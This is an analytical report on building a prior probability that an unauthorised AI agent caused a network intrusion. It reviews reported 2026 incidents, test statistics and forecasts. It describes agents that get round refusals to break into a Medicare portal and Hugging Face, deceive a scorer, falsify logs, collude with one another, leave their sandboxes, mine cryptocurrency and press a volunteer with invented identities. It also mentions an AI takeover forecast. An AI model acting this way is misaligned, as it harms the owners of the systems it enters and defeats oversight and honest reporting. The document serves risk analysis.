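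Confirming the vulnerability showed that the intrusion was possible, but not that OpenAI's agent carried it out. The public attribution rests mainly on OpenAI's admission. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems missed the intrusion.

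A government file of known incidents would therefore have shown no AI case in June, July or August, although one had occurred. This circularity makes an empty record weak evidence for a low prior.

The dates also give an analyst little reason to expect word from developers within days. OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after recording the incident. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the company explains the gap by saying it had been validating and investigating the facts. If developers notice and report incidents caused by their agents within a week in one case in five, a week's silence from a developer lowers the odds that its agent was responsible by only a fifth.

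OpenAI and Hugging Face made their match much faster because each had specific names for the other to check. An analyst should send developers the stolen account names, network addresses and exact times of the altered orders, rather than ask whether they have noticed anything odd. A defence ministry might hesitate to reveal these details about its supply network, but without them a developer would have to search a huge number of records and would not know what to look for.

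How much security the agent had to break is debatable. OpenAI told the agency that its model had made the server carry out instructions through the public interface, without a private account or password. A server that allows this has a serious fault, so one could blame the badly configured site as much as a determined intruder. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the site as a dated legacy system and quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said that blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way round them. If the full transcript shows that the agent met refusals and changed its approach, the site's fault explains how it got in but does not make the entry authorised.

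Officials' early descriptions of the agent's other activity were too reassuring. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that its contacts with three other sites appeared "entirely normal". One site belonged to the health institute from which the agent had tried to get non-public data, according to the December account. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, within at least five Australian government websites.

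### A state operation and a supposed break-in

Anthropic's records led to the opposite conclusion about the 2025 espionage campaign by a group the company labelled GTG-1002. People had chosen the targets and persuaded Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was helping with legitimate security tests. A victim's logs might have looked much like Hugging Face's, but the instructions in the developer's records distinguished the two cases.

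Those instructions alone could not show which government was involved. A company can see what its customers type and which accounts they use, but it needs other evidence to link those customers to a state. Outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's judgment about China's role on trust. The records are stronger evidence that people directed Claude than that the Chinese state employed those people.

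While researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training an agent model called ROME, a firewall flagged traffic from their training servers that looked like attempts to reach internal systems and mine cryptocurrency. They wrote in their paper on the model that they first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a faulty network setting or a break-in from outside. But the alerts recurred across several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic, which the agent's tasks had not required, coincided with its use of tools.

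An analyst who had seen only the firewall alerts would have had good reason to suspect criminals, since mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers is a familiar way to make money. The Alibaba researchers could quickly check whether an AI was responsible because their team held both sets of records. In the Hugging Face case, two companies held the records between them, and in the logistics case, the armed forces would not even know which developer to ask. The published account of ROME comes from its developers, so it has had less outside scrutiny than the attack on Hugging Face.

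### Unauthorised, accidental, negligent or hostile

People involved in these cases have described them differently, often in words that suit their position. Kwon called the Medicare breach accidental, and OpenAI said that its models had taken actions "we did not intend". Marles said that the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", but he also called the entry unauthorised and its impact "relatively minor". Asking who or what chose the act gives more consistent labels.

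| Case | Who or what chose the act | Label that fits best | Main support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents in a test | Unauthorised AI action | OpenAI's records, which METR partly checked |
| Medicare portal | An agent in a test | Unauthorised AI action | OpenAI's admission and the confirmed vulnerability |
| GTG-1002 | Human operators | State operation that used AI | Anthropic's records and its own attribution |
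| ROME | An agent in training | Unauthorised AI action | The developers' own account |

"Malfunction" is a poor description of the three unauthorised cases. An engineer could fairly call the failures in OpenAI's training and test arrangements a fault, but the agents chose another route when they met an obstacle, rather than merely executing fixed instructions with a bad result. An agency that filed such cases under "malfunction" would lose the precedents it needs to judge the next case.

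Negligence is a separate question of whether people took reasonable care. An agent can act without permission because somebody was careless. OpenAI staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and the company admits that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company's handling of the Medicare breach "was not good enough". Neither admission establishes negligence in law. In October the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken any law. Services Australia may share some responsibility for the state of the site, but that would not excuse OpenAI.

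None of the four cases clearly supports the hostile-AI hypothesis. GTG-1002 does not fit it, because people set the aims. The Medicare agent was looking for the statistics it had been asked to find. The ROME agent's mining is harder to interpret because its tasks did not require mining, but diverting computing power does not by itself show that the agent had an aim contrary to its developers' interests.

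The best argument for hostility comes from the Hugging Face case. The agents set out to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI wanted an honest test. Some also risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, an aim that appeared in the reasoning of 21 of the 100 agents whose motives METR's model classified. OpenAI had not assigned that aim, but it had trained its models to cooperate in other settings and thinks the habit carried over.

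However, the agents showed no wish to harm Hugging Face and sought its data only to pass a test. On the present evidence, they acted without authorisation and put a score above other people's property. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

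## Counts, test results and forecasts from which a prior could be built

The analyst can count the incidents of 2026, whereas her colleagues had nothing to count when they chose priors of one in a hundred and one in a million. To turn those incidents into a prior for the altered orders, she also needs to know how often the ordinary causes occur.

### Criminals, states and mistakes

Every year the telecoms company Verizon collects data on security incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. The summary of its latest report, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, covers more than 31,000 incidents from October 2024 to November 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, in which data reached someone who had no right to it.

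Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes 88 per cent of breaches to outsiders and 12 per cent to insiders. According to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), organised criminals took part in 87 per cent of the breaches by outsiders and state-affiliated groups in 15 per cent, a ratio of almost six to one.

That ratio is a poor guide to who attacked a military network when there is no ransom demand. Ransomware featured in 48 per cent of all breaches. If criminals carried out all of those attacks, excluding them would leave criminals with about 29 per cent of the original total and states with 13 per cent, a ratio of roughly 2.2 to one. The type of victim matters as much, since espionage was a motive in 13 per cent of all breaches but 33 per cent of those at public bodies and 71 per cent of those at utilities.

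The breach data are even less useful for estimating the likelihood of a malfunction. Verizon attributes 8 per cent of breaches to miscellaneous errors, such as sending a document to the wrong person, but a faulty reordering program that exposed no data would not count as a breach. The altered orders would not count either unless the intruder also took data, so the breach percentages apply only loosely to them.

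An AI acting on its own would be hard to find in these figures even if it had caused some of the breaches. Verizon's definitions of its actor categories mention governments, lone hackers, "Mother Nature" and random chance, but not AI systems. The data also end before the incidents of 2026.

Human attackers often use AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used it in one in four breaches over the past year, including for deepfake impersonation. Traces of an AI model in the logs are therefore ordinary in an attack run by people.

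### How many AI cases are on record

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their models entered real systems without authorisation during research or security tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked their way around restrictions, while the other three companies blamed misconfigured tests that left models connected to the internet. Misconfiguration does not explain everything the models did once online, since Meta's model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems.

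The count depends on what is counted. By 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80. No court has tested the state's allegations, and losing control of an agent in a test does not always mean the agent attacked anyone.

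OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data when Reuters published *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The number of organisations notified can exceed the number of incidents, because one group of agents may reach many organisations, and it can include organisations that suffered no harm. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that, according to OpenAI, a notice does not mean that a security incident occurred.

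Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a much larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands. Many come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, according to a Russian account of the story, *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026). In one set of tests without the usual safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox (a closed test environment) or change the sandbox's settings in 1.5 per cent of runs. Anthropic rated every case as low in severity because the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 incidents with no outside victims.

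METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is a smaller and better-described collection of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use rather than in a laboratory.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, though METR compiled the set before it examined the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case. For the 18 cases from its own tests, METR picked interesting examples from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. The set can therefore show what kinds of misconduct occur, but not how often.

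*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched public posts for cases of AI scheming outside laboratories. According to Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), the search found 698 separate incidents in 183,420 posts that had passed a first screening. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319 in half a year, but this may only reflect more people using agents and complaining about them. Some incidents, such as an agent inventing performance figures for its user, also did not involve breaking into any system.

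### Who reports the cases

Most AI intrusions are public only because the developer disclosed them. If OpenAI had disclosed 27 of 80 incidents, the public saw about a third. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that 80 is more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI answers that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. That objection is also fair when applied to the count, because nobody has compared other developers' internal records with their public statements in the same way.

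The number of cases from each company in METR's collection depends partly on how much the company discloses. Anthropic's published safety documents supplied 21 of the 44 cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, but this does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often.

Outside researchers have found some cases. Huamani and Burke report that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, used data on the open web to trace a rudimentary, failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. Transluce also found activity aimed at other government bodies, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. A count based on developers' admissions will omit such cases until a developer acknowledges them.

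It will also leave out agents whose owners haven't noticed anything wrong. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, security specialists say that businesses without good monitoring could miss unwanted actions by their own agents. The backlog agent, which logistics staff set to work on late orders, would be one such case.

An analyst could estimate how many incidents are missing from the record by comparing two independently compiled lists. Suppose Transluce found 20 incidents and OpenAI's own review had caught ten of them. That would suggest the review catches about half of all incidents, so if OpenAI's list had 80, the total would be about 160. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to find the same conspicuous cases. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI is now giving Transluce, METR and two other groups access to its internal systems.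 If these groups work from the company's own records, their lists will no longer be independent of OpenAI's.

### Ten runs out of 122

One advantage of a test is that the number of runs is known. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

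| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8 per cent depends on which models AISI included. The rate was 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and about 1 per cent for the other models combined. If the runs were independent, the true rate for the same mix of models could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14 per cent. But one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the real uncertainty is wider.

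The settings also encouraged this behaviour. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Agents in other runs misbehaved with workable instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside these tests.

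OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review of billions of agent runs. If a billion runs had contained only the 80 incidents it reported to California, the rate would be one in 12 million, about a million times lower than AISI's 8 per cent. This figure is too low, because hundreds of runs can belong to one incident and a review can miss others. Still, the rate for ordinary work must be far below 8 per cent. At 8 per cent, agents performing a million tasks a day would act against outsiders 80,000 times a day, and the victims would have noticed.

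To turn either rate into a prior for the altered orders, the analyst would also need to know how many agents could reach the supply network, how often states and criminals tamper with it, and how often it malfunctions.

### What an investigator expected and found

Expert judgment might fill some of these gaps. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote about how it changed her view. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, perhaps leaving each other an occasional note, and that they wanted the answers to their tests. She was wrong about the scale, the messaging and the motive. She also hadn't expected agents to sacrifice their own tasks for the group or to go to such lengths to falsify logs.

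Cotra now considers the attack more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she imagines beginning inside an AI company. At the end of August she wrote that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation of their own inside such a company. She was forecasting only that agents would be capable of this first step, though some readers took it as a forecast of a takeover within six months.

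Her judgment deserves weight because she had read the agents' transcripts, and because everything that surprised her made the incident look worse. People who know such a case only from the company's first announcement may therefore underestimate it. But this was the most severe incident OpenAI has found, so what surprised her is weak evidence about a typical one. She was also judging what agents can do, not how often they do it, which is what a prior depends on.

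The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a five-level scale that starts at 0. This severity rating can't be converted into a probability either. A more useful forecast would estimate, for example, how many of the next 1,000 serious intrusions into government networks whose cause is established are found to have been carried out by an AI acting without permission.

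### Two priors for the altered orders

The analyst can now build a prior from all intrusions. She uses Verizon's count of 22,000 breaches with ordinary causes. For the AI cases, she tries both 27, the number of incidents OpenAI has made public, and 100, roughly the number of organisations OpenAI has notified.

For a narrower prior, she counts only intrusions that ran at machine speed and brought no ransom demand or claim of responsibility. Excluding ransomware removes 48 per cent of Verizon's breaches and leaves about 11,400. Verizon does not report how many of those ran at machine speed and went unclaimed, so she tries three guesses. She assumes that every AI case fits the description.

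| Intrusions counted | With ordinary causes | Prior with 27 AI cases | Prior with 100 AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 22,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| No ransomware, and half fast and unclaimed | 5,720 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| No ransomware, and 5% fast and unclaimed | 572 | 4.5% | 15% |
| No ransomware, and 1% fast and unclaimed | 114 | 19% | 47% |

With 100 AI cases and the middle guess, the narrow prior is 15 per cent, about 33 times the prior from all breaches. Most of the gap depends on what "machine speed" means. If it means only that someone changed records faster than a person can type, any script qualifies, and half may be a sensible guess for the share of human-run intrusions that fit. If it means that the intruder also made every decision within seconds, few human-run intrusions fit and the prior could approach 50 per cent. The altered orders fall between these two definitions.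 The changes were fast and the switch to a second account took less than a minute, but an operator could have arranged both in advance.

Finding that an AI model took part in a breach would still leave it unlikely that the AI acted alone. If attackers used AI in a quarter of the 22,000 breaches, there would be 5,500 human-run cases involving AI, compared with 100 in which an AI acted alone, giving a prior of 1.8 per cent for the latter.

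The narrow prior already uses the speed and the missing ransom demand as evidence, so the analyst must not count them again. Her earlier likelihood ratio of 3.2 included factors for the quick switch and for the absence of pauses in the logs, which are largely the same evidence as machine speed. Without those factors the ratio is about 1.3, which raises the narrow prior from 15 to 19 per cent. The full ratio raises the broad prior from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent. Under Directive 203 she would write "very unlikely" for the narrow estimate and "almost no chance" for the broad one.

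Yet both results lead to the same decisions on the four measures she assessed for the defence secretary. Both are above the 1 per cent or less that would justify asking developers for records, isolating the network for a day or delaying retaliation, but below the 23 per cent that would justify shutting down every military network. This agreement depends on the number of AI cases, though. With 27 instead of 100, the broad prior gives 0.4 per cent, and none of the measures is worthwhile.

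These priors also mix two periods, since Verizon's data end in November 2025 and the AI cases date mostly from 2026. Verizon's data cover only part of the world's intrusions, which makes the AI share look too large, while undisclosed AI cases make it look too small. None of the publicly named targets is a military supply network, and many were public websites. If the supply network is cut off from the internet, both priors should fall. Even so, a prior of one in a million is hard to defend for unauthorised AI action in general, because with 27 known cases it would require 27 million other intrusions.

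### A hostile AI attacking a state

Unauthorised agents have reached government systems, including the Medicare portal. An attempt on the Department of Education's website failed. OpenAI's agents also took data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, though Huamani and Burke report that this information was public. No documented case shows an AI system attacking a state to pursue hostile aims of its own. Where investigators have established a motive, the agents were usually trying to complete a task people had given them. AISI says this about its own incident, and OpenAI says it about the attack on Hugging Face.

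If none of 100 cases was hostile, Laplace's rule puts the hostile share of unauthorised actions at about 1 per cent. That makes the broad prior for a hostile AI about one in 23,000 and the narrow one about one in 700.

But investigators have examined motives closely in only a few cases. If they knew the motive in ten and found no hostility, the same rule would give a share of 8 per cent, and the broad prior would rise to about one in 2,700. It would rise only because the analyst knew less. The cases on record also come mostly from agents that made little effort to hide, and a hostile agent would have more reason to hide.
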